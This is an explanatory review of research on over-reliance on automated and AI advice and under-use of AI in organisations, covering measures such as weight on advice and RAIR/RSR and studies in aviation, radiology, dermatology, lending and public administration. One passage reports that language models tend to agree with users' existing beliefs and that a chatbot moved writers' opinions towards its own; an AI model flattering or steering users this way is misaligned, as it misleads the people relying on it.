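# Over-reliance on automated decisions and under-use of AI in organisations: the evidence on both criticisms

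## What are the two criticisms, and what do the terms mean?

Many organisations now make decisions using automated advice, which is a score, alert or recommendation that a computer system produces and a person or another system acts on. Banks use it to decide on loans, hospitals to pick out patients for further tests, and public agencies to find payments that look wrong. Some critics say that staff act on this advice without checking it, while others say that organisations leave useful systems unused.

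For example, a lender's model might estimate a 12% chance that a loan applicant will default. The lender has set its limit at 10%, so the loan officer's screen shows a recommendation to decline. The officer is the reviewer, the person who sees the recommendation and makes the decision. She can accept the recommendation or enter an override, a decision that departs from it. Her managers have already set most of the conditions she works under, including the limit, what else appears on the screen, how many applications she must clear in an hour, and whether an override needs a written reason. In a checklist on human intervention, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) advises that the effectiveness of human oversight depends significantly on how organisations design and implement it. Both criticisms are therefore aimed at managers as much as at reviewers.

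### Acting on output that nobody has checked

In a hypothetical benefits office, a computer compares payment records with income data from the tax authority. If a claimant's yearly income looks higher than she declared, the computer drafts a debt notice. A clerk approves several hundred of these a day with one click each. But entitlement depends on income in each fortnight, and the tax data give only a yearly total, so a woman who worked from January to June and claimed from July receives a demand for money she does not owe.

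Critics of such an office would argue that nobody there is really deciding. The matching program has no information about when the income arrived, the clerk who could find out has no time to look, and the claimant has to prove the mistake. Some would add that involving the clerk is worse than openly automating the process, because her presence lets the office describe it as supervised.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe over-reliance on language models as relying on them beyond their warranted capabilities, either by accepting incorrect outputs or by delegating decisions that people should have kept. They also warn that when many hospitals or utilities buy the same system, one flaw can cause failures in all of them, a danger that no single reviewer can see.

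### Leaving useful systems unused

In a hypothetical case of under-use, a hospital tries out a program that detects early diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. In a trial on the hospital's own patients, the program matches the specialists' accuracy and gives its result the same day. Two years later it is still not in use, because the purchasing office wants a new tender, the lawyers worry about who would be responsible for a missed case, and no manager has the job of introducing it. Patients wait five months for a specialist, and a few lose sight that earlier treatment would have saved, but there is no inquiry because no identifiable decision went wrong.

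Critics of under-use argue that it causes harm as real as a wrongful debt notice but much harder to see. In *The underuse of AI in the health sector*, Pagallo, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2023) discuss a 2020 statement in which the European Parliament called under-use a "major threat". They treat the loss as an opportunity cost, meaning the gains in productivity and quality that a health system forgoes by not using AI, minus the cost of buying and maintaining it. They concede that work on measuring this opportunity cost is at an early stage.

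Governments and companies that sell AI both complain that it is under-used. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) describes the uptake of AI in European healthcare as "limited and uneven" and encourages companies and public bodies to follow an "AI first policy", which includes weighing benefits against risks. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) calls the problem "capability overhang", meaning the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries capture from them. Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, makes the case to governments on OpenAI's behalf and offers the company's own programme as a remedy. His evidence is that a typical power user draws on about seven times more of the models' "thinking capabilities" than a typical user. That figure measures how intensively people use the product, not what lighter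 users lose, and some heavy users may be relying on it too much.

Writers also disagree about what makes under-use a failing. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) say that a society underuses AI when it holds back "for what might be broadly described as the wrong reasons", such as fear, ignorance or an excessive reaction to a risk. By a stricter test, based on results, an organisation underuses AI when it fails to adopt a system that would improve its decisions by more than the system costs. The two tests can give different answers. A hospital that refuses a bad product out of fear fails the first test but loses nothing by refusing. If it waits for better evidence about a good product, it may have an excellent reason and still lose patients. Judged by results, the eye clinic underuses AI only if the program performs as well in routine work as it did in the trial, and if the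 benefit still exceeds the cost when staff time and extra checks are included.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Much of the vocabulary for these failings comes from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman, a psychologist at the Catholic University of America, and Riley, a researcher at the technology company Honeywell. They used four terms to classify how people deal with automation.

*Use* is the operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which can lead operators to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. The term does not imply malice here, though it does in much of the later writing on AI. Floridi and colleagues, for example, call inadvertent excess "overuse" and keep "misuse" for wilful harm.

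*Disuse* is the neglect or under-use of automation, and Parasuraman and Riley trace it most often to false alarms. When a condition is rare, even a fairly accurate alarm can be wrong most of the times it sounds. Suppose one patient in a thousand has the condition, and the alarm sounds for 90% of patients who have it and 5% of those who don't. Among 100,000 patients, it sounds for 90 of the 100 who have the condition and 4,995 of the 99,900 who don't. Fewer than two alarms in a hundred are real, and nurses who learn this will stop running to the bedside. Designers cause this when they balance false alarms against missed cases without considering how rare the condition is.

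*Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate whatever they can without due regard for the effect on people's performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. The clerk who clicks through debt notices has such a job. Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse promotes both misuse and disuse, so an operator's mistakes can result from how someone else designed the system.

### Biases, errors and aversion

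Researchers use other terms for what happens in a single decision. Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output more weight than it deserves and to discount, or not look for, evidence against it. *Automation*, a 1990s report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, separates two errors that can result. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. In a commission error, they follow wrong automated advice without checking it against other available information, or despite signs that contradict it.

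Complacency, a related term, means that an operator watches an automated process less closely than it needs. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that it arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

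Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to prefer a human's judgement over an algorithm's even when the algorithm is at least as accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues list several sources of this distrust, including people's inflated view of their own ability, the memory of a machine's past errors and a general discomfort with automation.

Bias, complacency and aversion are dispositions. Reliance is an act, and where a system has given advice there are four possible outcomes.

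| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer follows it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| The reviewer rejects it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Omission errors fit the scheme only if the system's silence counts as advice that nothing is wrong, and a busy reviewer may well treat it that way. An act of over-reliance also does not prove bias. A reviewer whose system is right 99 times in 100 will sometimes accept a mistake that nothing in the file could have revealed, so researchers need more than a count of errors to tell bias from justified trust. Trust is an attitude, and Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish it from reliance because people also follow advice for reasons unrelated to trust, such as saving time.

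### From the cockpit to AI agents

The study of automation bias developed around aviation. Human error had contributed to many accidents, so the industry gave computers more of the work of flying, including navigation, fuel-efficient routing and fault detection. Skitka and her collaborator Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, suspected that these aids would also create new kinds of human error. A similar problem arose at sea when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not notice that a navigation system had failed, and the ship drifted off course for about a day before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost much of the benefit. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) summarised the research as showing that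 operators often rely on automation too much and also often use it too little.

Clinical decision aids, programs that use a patient's record to suggest a diagnosis or warn of a danger, brought the same problems into medicine. Doctors may have to wait days to learn whether a warning was right, whereas pilots can usually check an alert against a gauge. False alarms also mattered in medicine. Pagallo and colleagues describe a team that tracked how often one aid fired and how often clinicians used it. After the team adjusted the aid in response to users' comments, it fired less often and clinicians used it more.

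Older decision aids gave one answer, which was right or wrong, whereas a language model can produce several paragraphs that are partly right, in a fluent and confident tone. Ibrahim and colleagues add that models tend to agree with what the user already believes. On questions without an agreed answer, such as a choice of career, it is hard even to establish that someone has relied too much on a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both the opinions in their texts and their own opinions moved towards those the chatbot suggested.

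AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, change the reviewer's job again. She may see only finished work and a request for approval, with no recommendation. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) studied how to test people's skill with an AI assistant. Their design had to account for candidates who cannot do the human part of a task and submit the AI's output unchanged, which is often good enough to pass with current models. They also report that a recent review found no validated test of whether an individual can control agents, which includes setting their permissions and checking their work independently.

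### Reliance and adoption

"Using AI" can refer to either reliance or adoption. When a loan officer decides whether to accept a model's recommendation on a particular application, the question is one of reliance. Adoption is the lender's decision about whether to use the model in its work at all. Different people make these two decisions, on different evidence and often years apart.

Adoption here also means more than buying a tool. Pagallo and colleagues use the word only for the acquisition, which they distinguish from actual use and from "appropriation", meaning that staff have mastered the tool. For example, a hospital can own a program that no ward uses, or one that every ward uses but hardly anyone understands.

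Evidence about how individuals use AI is a poor guide to how organisations use it, and vice versa. A survey showing that most firms in an industry have adopted AI does not show whether their staff catch its mistakes. Nor does a laboratory study in which students reject an algorithm's good advice show that hospitals are failing to buy good algorithms, since a hospital's decision may depend on its budget or on procurement law. Organisations can over-rely on AI too, however. In a healthcare example from Ibrahim and colleagues, a doctor who follows an incorrect AI diagnosis makes an individual error, while a hospital system that introduces AI diagnosis without adequate means of verifying it makes an institutional one.

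### How one organisation can deserve both criticisms

An organisation can rely on automated advice too much and too little at the same time, because the same staff can follow some wrong advice and reject some correct advice. The French data protection authority, CNIL (2024), warns that human intervention can worsen an automated system's results through blind acceptance or through rejection on principle.

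One of Skitka's experiments shows that the same system can both help and harm performance. Eighty students monitored a simulated flight through 100 events, and half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid missed six events and gave wrong instructions on six more. The students knew that it could fail and that their gauges could not. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, against 0.18 for those without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Overall, however, they averaged more correct responses, 88.67 against 83.68. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. Removing the aid would therefore have made overall performance worse, but keeping it without dealing with those twelve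 events would have meant accepting errors that the gauges could have prevented.

Larger organisations can over-rely on a system and under-use it at the same time, even if each person treats it consistently. Suppose a hospital installs an alarm for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and sets it to sound too easily. Day staff learn to ignore it and dismiss some true warnings. Night staff, who are fewer, assume a patient is safe when the alarm doesn't sound, and miss the cases it fails to detect. The benefits office could also make both mistakes in choosing what to use automation for. It sends out debts based on an unchecked data match, and it may never have used the same data to look for people it has underpaid.

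Each failing can also lead to the other. Floridi and colleagues warn that AI "may be underused out of fear of overuse or misuse", and a hospital board that has read about wrongful debt notices has some reason to put off the eye program. In the other direction, Bengio and colleagues note that incentives to deploy AI quickly can leave organisations little opportunity to evaluate its effects. Blunt instructions to staff also reduce one error at the expense of the other. If the hospital tells its nurses to act on every sepsis alarm, they will dismiss fewer true warnings but treat more patients who are not ill; telling them to be sceptical will have the opposite effect. To reduce both errors, the hospital has to give them a better alarm or a better way of telling which alarms are real.

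## How can over-reliance be told apart from justified trust?

An AI system's acceptance rate, the share of its recommendations that staff accept, is not enough to show whether they rely on it too much. If a lender's officers accept 95% of recommendations, they may be approving them without checking. But the model may also be right 95% of the time, or the officers may have reached the same conclusions on their own.

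Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that the rate at which people accept an AI's recommendations reveals little about the quality of their decisions. Suppose an AI is right on seven of ten yes-or-no decisions, and a reviewer accepts seven of its recommendations and overrides three. If she overrides the three wrong ones, all ten final decisions are right. If she overrides three of the right ones, only four are. Her accuracy can therefore range from 40% to 100% with the same 70% acceptance rate.

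An acceptance rate also includes cases where the advice made no difference. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed four studies in which 330 clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's suggestion and then gave a final diagnosis. The final diagnosis matched the AI's in 79% of cases, but the clinicians had switched to the AI's answer in only 7%. In two of the studies, the agreement rates were almost identical, at 71% for radiologists reading knee scans and 72% for orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures. Yet the radiologists switched to the AI's answer in 3% of cases and the orthopaedists in 19%. The 19% is a rough figure because it comes from seven doctors and twelve X-rays, but the AI clearly influenced the two groups to different degrees.

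### First judgement, advice, final judgement

To find out what the advice changed, researchers ask for the reviewer's judgement before and after she sees it. Psychologists first used this design to study how people take advice from other people.

When the judgement is a number, the usual measure is the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a loan officer first puts an applicant's chance of default at 20%. The model's estimate is 12%, and she settles on 14%. Her weight on advice is (14 − 20) / (12 − 20) = 0.75, which means she moved three quarters of the way towards the model's estimate. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it completely. The weight is undefined if her first estimate equals the model's, because the formula then divides by zero.

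The weight measures how far the advice moved her, but not whether she was right to move. If 20% was the better estimate, she should have kept it. The formula is also of little use for yes-or-no decisions, because a person can't move partway towards the advice.

For those decisions, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, look only at cases where the reviewer's first judgement and the advice differ. One of the two is then right, and she either switches or stays, which gives four possible outcomes. They summarise these with two rates:

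- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of right advice that she adopts when her first judgement was wrong.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of wrong advice that she resists when her first judgement was right.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect reviewer would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because when a reviewer's answer never changes, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself.

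### A worked example

Suppose a reviewer and an AI each judge the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases. Both are right in 660, only the AI is right in 190, only the reviewer is right in 90, and neither is right in 60. The reviewer alone would get 750 right and the AI alone 850. They disagree only in the 280 cases where one is right and the other wrong, because a yes-or-no question has just one wrong answer.

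The table compares two reviewers who start from these first judgements. Reviewer A follows the AI in 70% of disagreements, whether or not the AI is right. Reviewer B is better at telling good advice from bad, with a RAIR of 0.9 and an RSR of 0.6.

| What happens when they disagree | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts right advice | 133 | 171 |
| Rejects right advice (under-reliance) | 57 | 19 |
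| Resists wrong advice | 27 | 54 |
| Follows wrong advice (over-reliance) | 63 | 36 |
| Total score, with the 660 cases where both were right | 820 | 885 |

Acceptance rates would not distinguish A from B. A's final decision matches the AI's in 92% of cases and B's in 93%, including cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. A reviewer who never looked at the AI would still match it in 72%.

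Reviewer B beats the AI alone and A does not. To see what makes the difference, write the reviewer's score as 660 + 190 × RAIR + 90 × RSR. The AI's score is 660 + 190. The reviewer's is higher only if

90 × RSR > 190 × (1 − RAIR)

The left side is the number of AI mistakes she prevents, and the right side is the number of pieces of good advice she rejects. B prevents 54 mistakes and rejects 19 pieces of good advice, so she gets 35 more cases right than the AI. A prevents 27 mistakes and rejects 57 pieces of good advice, so she gets 30 fewer right. The condition is demanding because the AI is right in most disagreements. Even a reviewer who resisted every piece of wrong advice would have to adopt more than 53% of the right advice to outperform the AI.

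A reviewer who cannot tell right advice from wrong cannot, on average, outperform the AI by rejecting some of its advice. If she rejects a tenth of the advice she disagrees with, she prevents 9 mistakes but discards 19 good recommendations, and the ratio is the same whatever share she rejects. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that this holds for yes-or-no decisions whenever the AI performs better than chance.

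The two rates also show whether a reviewer can tell right advice from wrong. If she can, she adopts right advice more often than she gives in to wrong advice, so RAIR and RSR add up to more than 1. The sum is 1 for A and 1.5 for B.

In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. Without explanations, the participants adopted 30% of the right advice (a RAIR of 29.59%) and resisted 72% of the wrong advice (an RSR of 71.87%). They therefore followed right advice hardly more often than wrong advice, which they followed 28% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but a general reluctance to change their minds would explain both figures. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict,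 RAIR rose to 38.87% and RSR barely changed, so the participants had become slightly better at telling right advice from wrong.

Reporting only one of the rates can therefore mislead. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led people to follow correct advice more often but also to reject wrong advice less often. Reporting only RAIR would have made those explanations look successful.

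Combining the rates into one score can hide the same problem. If A followed the AI in 90% of disagreements instead of 70%, her score would rise from 820 to 840, although she would be no better at spotting errors. Something similar may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. Participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the experiment found no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

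### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Whether Reviewer A's 63 over-reliance errors show too much trust depends on what she could have known. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people may learn to recognise, from random ones, which have no pattern. If all the AI's errors were random, her best policy would be to follow it every time. She would then make 90 over-reliance errors and score 850, and her trust would be justified.

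Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of reliance leads to contradictions. For example, a person using an AI may score higher than she would alone but lower than the AI would alone, which suggests that she should follow it more. Yet she may also make more over-reliance errors than under-reliance errors, which suggests that she should follow it less.

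One proposal is to compare the reviewer with an ideal one who has the same information and draws the right conclusions from it. By this definition, she over-relies only if she sides with the AI in a larger share of disagreements than the ideal reviewer would. Her losses can then be divided into those from following the AI too often or too rarely and those from following it in the wrong cases.

If A's files always contain enough information to settle who is right, the ideal reviewer would follow the AI only in the 190 disagreements where it is right, and would score 940. A follows it in 196. With the best possible choice of 196, she would have followed all 190 right recommendations and six wrong ones, and scored 934. Of the 120 cases by which she falls short of the ideal, six are due to her overall level of reliance and 114 to following the AI in the wrong cases. If the files instead contain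 nothing useful, the ideal reviewer would follow the AI every time, and A would be relying on it too little, even though she followed the same 63 wrong recommendations.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI's help. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal reviewer would have, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of their losses came from following it on the wrong questions. The ideal is hard to estimate because researchers cannot directly observe how much information a question provides, but the conclusion held under both a generous and a cautious estimate.

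The students in Skitka's experiment could always check reliable gauges. An auditor of real decisions has to find out whether the case file contained anything that contradicted the advice, and whether the reviewer had time to look for it.

### One reviewer, three rates of over-reliance

Researchers disagree on which cases to count. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three approaches. Ten experiments used a "traditional" view, which compares the advice with the final decision. Ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a "dominance" view, which asks whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision. When a person starts with a wrong answer and then adopts correct advice, the result is "appropriate reliance" under the traditional view and "correct AI reliance" under Schemmer and colleagues'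 approach, but the dominance view classes this success as "beneficial over-reliance".

The over-reliance rate also depends on which cases are counted. The AI in the example gives wrong advice 150 times, and A's final decision matches it in 123 of those cases, so on the traditional view she over-relies 82% of the time. But in 60 of those 123 cases, she had already made the same mistake herself. Schemmer and colleagues' approach excludes these 60 cases, which leaves 63 out of 90, or 70%. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides the same 63 errors by all 280 disagreements, which gives 22.5%. Anyone comparing over-reliance rates from different studies therefore has to check which denominator each study used.

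Some of the disagreement is about what reliance is. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) infers reliance whenever a user follows advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) side with Schemmer and colleagues and exclude cases where the user's initial judgement already matched the AI's advice.

The review also found that 13 of the 22 experiments measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance, so this research has paid more attention to over-reliance than to under-use. Twenty experiments used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. There are also errors in the published formulas. Raees and Papangelis invert the fraction for weight on advice in their appendix, which would turn the loan officer's 0.75 into 1.33.

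### What an organisation can measure

In most workplaces, there is no first judgement to compare with the final decision. The loan officer sees the recommendation as soon as she opens the file. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions work this way, and that people who have to commit to a first judgement may then cling to it. If so, people may under-rely on AI more in two-step experiments than they would at work.

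A manager who later learns the right answers could still compare how often a reviewer accepted the AI's right and wrong advice, but this comparison can make someone who ignores the AI look discerning. In the 1,000 cases, a reviewer who never looks at the AI agrees with 78% of its right recommendations and only 40% of its wrong ones. The organisation could measure how the advice affects decisions by hiding it in a random sample of cases until the reviewer has recorded her own view.

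RAIR and RSR also count all errors as equally serious. The lender's limit of a 10% default risk makes sense if one default costs nine times as much as one repaid loan earns. Suppose the model recommends declining 100 applicants who each have a 12% risk, and an officer approves them all. On average 88 repay, so most of her overrides look right. But if each repaid loan earns one unit, the lender gains 88 units from those loans and loses 108 on the 12 defaults. Guo and colleagues instead score decisions by their expected payoff, which would count the model's advice as right for all 100 applicants.

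Other decisions have no right answer to score against. Two doctors may disagree about whether to operate on a frail patient, and even the result of the operation may not settle who was right. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) raises the same difficulty for personal and moral advice. It also cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. Measures that leave out cases of agreement would miss this lack of scrutiny.

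A user may form her view during a conversation with a language model, leaving no separate first judgement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the model's text remains in her final draft, whether she opens its sources, and whether she achieves her goal, which may take weeks to become clear. Under their outcome-based definition, she over-relies if she follows the model and does not get the result she wanted. This definition can be used when there is no known correct answer, but a user who was merely unlucky can be counted as over-relying, for example if a sensible career move ends in redundancy.

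### When the decision hides the right answer

Sometimes a right answer exists, but the decision prevents anyone from learning it. A lender sees whether approved applicants repay, but not whether refused applicants would have repaid. This is called the selective labels problem.

Suppose the model recommends refusing 200 applicants. The officer overrides it for 20 of them, and 18 repay. She follows it for the other 180. If she chose the 20 more or less at random, about 162 of the 180 would probably have repaid. If she chose them because she had information that the model lacked, far fewer of the 180 might have repaid. The lender's records look the same in both cases, but in the first the officer followed far more wrong advice.

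The records also reveal only some of the mistakes. If the officer follows bad advice to approve a loan, the default exposes the mistake, but if she follows bad advice to refuse one, there is no repayment record to expose it. A lender that studies only its defaults will therefore miss the second kind of over-reliance. A tax office that audits only the returns its system flags has a similar problem, because it finds the false alarms but not the omission errors.

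The lender can recover some of the missing information by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, and accepting the losses. If it assigns applications to officers at random, it can also compare lenient officers with strict ones. Lenient officers approve some applicants whom strict ones would refuse, and repayments on those loans show how many good customers the strict officers turn away. A court cannot reasonably release defendants at random to test a risk score, but where cases are assigned to judges at random, researchers can make the same comparison between lenient and strict judges.

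## How often do people follow automated advice that is wrong?

Published estimates of how often people follow wrong automated advice range from about 2% to more than 60%. A single experiment can produce both figures, depending on which cases researchers count. How often people follow wrong advice also varies with the task, the people doing it and how easily they could have discovered the error.

One of the highest rates comes from the flight simulation described earlier, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Students with the aid followed 65% of its wrong instructions and missed 41% of the events it failed to announce. Students without the aid missed 3% of those events. The result is unusually clear because the second group shows how often people made the same mistakes without the aid. But the participants were students who lost nothing if the simulated flight went badly.

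### Professionals given right and wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
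|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were about twice as accurate as the others but still misgraded more than half of the images.

The table shows that inexperienced radiologists misgraded 80% of the images that came with wrong advice, but they may have followed the advice less often than that. Nobody graded the images without a suggestion, so the radiologists might have misgraded some of the 12 anyway. A radiologist could also have rejected the suggestion and chosen a different wrong grade. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on AI and clinical reasoning and concluded that the evidence of harm from reliance comes from single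 studies or studies with limited designs, which cannot establish how large the harm is.

Physicians with AI training also make these errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received versions in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six.

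Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The group given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given some wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group given error-free advice and 76.1% in the other group.

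These averages include three patients for whom both groups received the same sound advice. If the errors did not affect physicians' scores for those patients, the gap for the other three was about 28 points. The gap may have been wider among physicians who read the advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

However, the trial had no group that worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from help that the second group missed rather than from harm that the errors caused. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline without AI advice. In that study, wrong AI advice reduced the participants' accuracy to significantly below the baseline.

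### Right judgements that wrong advice overturned

A stricter measure counts only cases in which the reviewer was right at first and changed her answer after seeing wrong advice. In a 2012 systematic review of 74 studies of automation bias, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt proposed this measure and called such cases negative consultations. The studies that used it covered several medical specialties and found rates between 6% and 11%.

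*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rate of about 7% in pathology, counting the right estimates that experts replaced with wrong ones after inaccurate AI guidance, although their estimates improved overall. The 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI's prediction for each image.

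The AI may not have caused all of that 7%. A pathologist who sees the same image twice, weeks apart, will sometimes give two different estimates. No group in the experiment repeated the task without help. The rate also depends on how close to the true percentage an estimate has to be to count as right.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far experts moved their estimates towards the AI's prediction. In their final estimates, the experts gave it almost as much weight as their own first judgement. People usually give advice less weight, moving about 30% of the way towards it on average, although general practitioners in another study moved 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate of a patient's cancer risk. Moving halfway is generally sensible when the advice is independent and well meant, so the experts' average shift was not in itself excessive. It did harm when the AI was less accurate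 than the expert.

An experiment with dermatologists shows how much the rate of following wrong advice depends on the denominator. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer 16 dermatology questions each, for a total of 736 decisions. After recording an answer, each physician saw a language-model system's answer and the medical sources it cited, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could then change their own.

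The physicians were right in 70.8% of cases before they saw the system's answer and 82.6% afterwards. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The system was right in six of those 23 cases, so wrong advice cannot explain those errors. The other 17 are over-reliance errors, and the table shows four ways to express them as a rate.

| Cases counted | Over-reliance errors | Rate |
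|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 17 of 736 | 2.3% |
| The physician was right at first | 17 of 521 | 3.3% |
| The physician was right at first and the system was wrong | 17 of 48 | 35.4% |
| As above, and the physician thought a cited source supported the system | 15 of 23 | 65.2% |

A hospital would weigh the 2.3% against the 110 corrections to judge how much damage the system does, and would use the 35.4% to judge whether its physicians can catch the system's mistakes. As the last row shows, physicians gave up a right answer in most cases when they believed the sources supported a wrong one, but in only 2 of 25 cases when they saw no support. The numbers are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the higher rate runs from 47% to 83%, but the difference between the two situations is too large to be due to chance.

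### Does it matter that the adviser is a machine?

People might follow wrong advice just as often if it came from a colleague. To test this, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 online participants whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated. Every face came with a prediction, which half of the participants believed came from an AI and the other half believed came from people. In both groups, half of the predictions were wrong.

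Whether the predictions came from an AI or from people made no significant difference. Participants agreed with an average of 17.9 of the 40 wrong predictions when they came from an AI, and with 16.7 when they came from people. Across both groups, they agreed with 43% of wrong predictions and 76% of right ones. Pearson and colleagues took this as a sign that people used the predictions strategically, relying on them more when they were useful.

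But Pearson and colleagues also compare their participants with people in an earlier study who judged such faces without help and were right 67% of the time. Those people's own mistakes would have matched 33% of wrong predictions. Compared with that 33% error rate, wrong predictions increased errors by 10 percentage points and right ones reduced them by 9.

Even that comparison may be too favourable. The 80 faces in the experiment were slightly easier than average, and people in the earlier study had classified them correctly about 71% of the time. Against that baseline, wrong predictions raised the error rate by 14 percentage points and right ones lowered it by only 5, so there is little sign that participants used the predictions strategically. Their own accounts of their reliance were also a poor guide. Those who said they had always used the predictions agreed with them for only 50 of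 the 80 faces.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, two with members of the public (605 and 904 people) and one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a decision about teachers' employment contracts. They saw a prediction of how well each teacher would perform, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that cast doubt on the prediction. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three studies.

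This is strong evidence that people do not generally defer to machines, because the samples were large and the result held three times. It leaves open whether people give too much weight to advice from any source. Someone who accepts a doubtful score from an algorithm as readily as she would from an expert shows no automation bias in this comparison, but she may still be relying too much on the algorithm.

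In their second study, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found a different problem, which they call selective adherence. People were more willing to follow a prediction when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third study did not show the same pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran that study soon after a national scandal over discriminatory use of an algorithm in childcare benefits, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. That is plausible, but they had no measurements of civil servants from before the scandal.

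An organisation can miss selective adherence if it looks only at how often its staff accept wrong advice overall. Suppose a benefits office finds that its clerks accept 30% of wrong fraud alerts. They might be accepting 50% of the wrong alerts about one ethnic group and 10% of those about another. The office could then be treating one group of claimants very badly despite a modest overall rate, and it would see this in its records only if it broke the rate down by group.

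People's response to a machine's advice also depends on what they know about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task, with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this levelled off among people who knew most. The participants were members of the public, and military personnel have training, procedures and responsibilities that might change the pattern in either direction.

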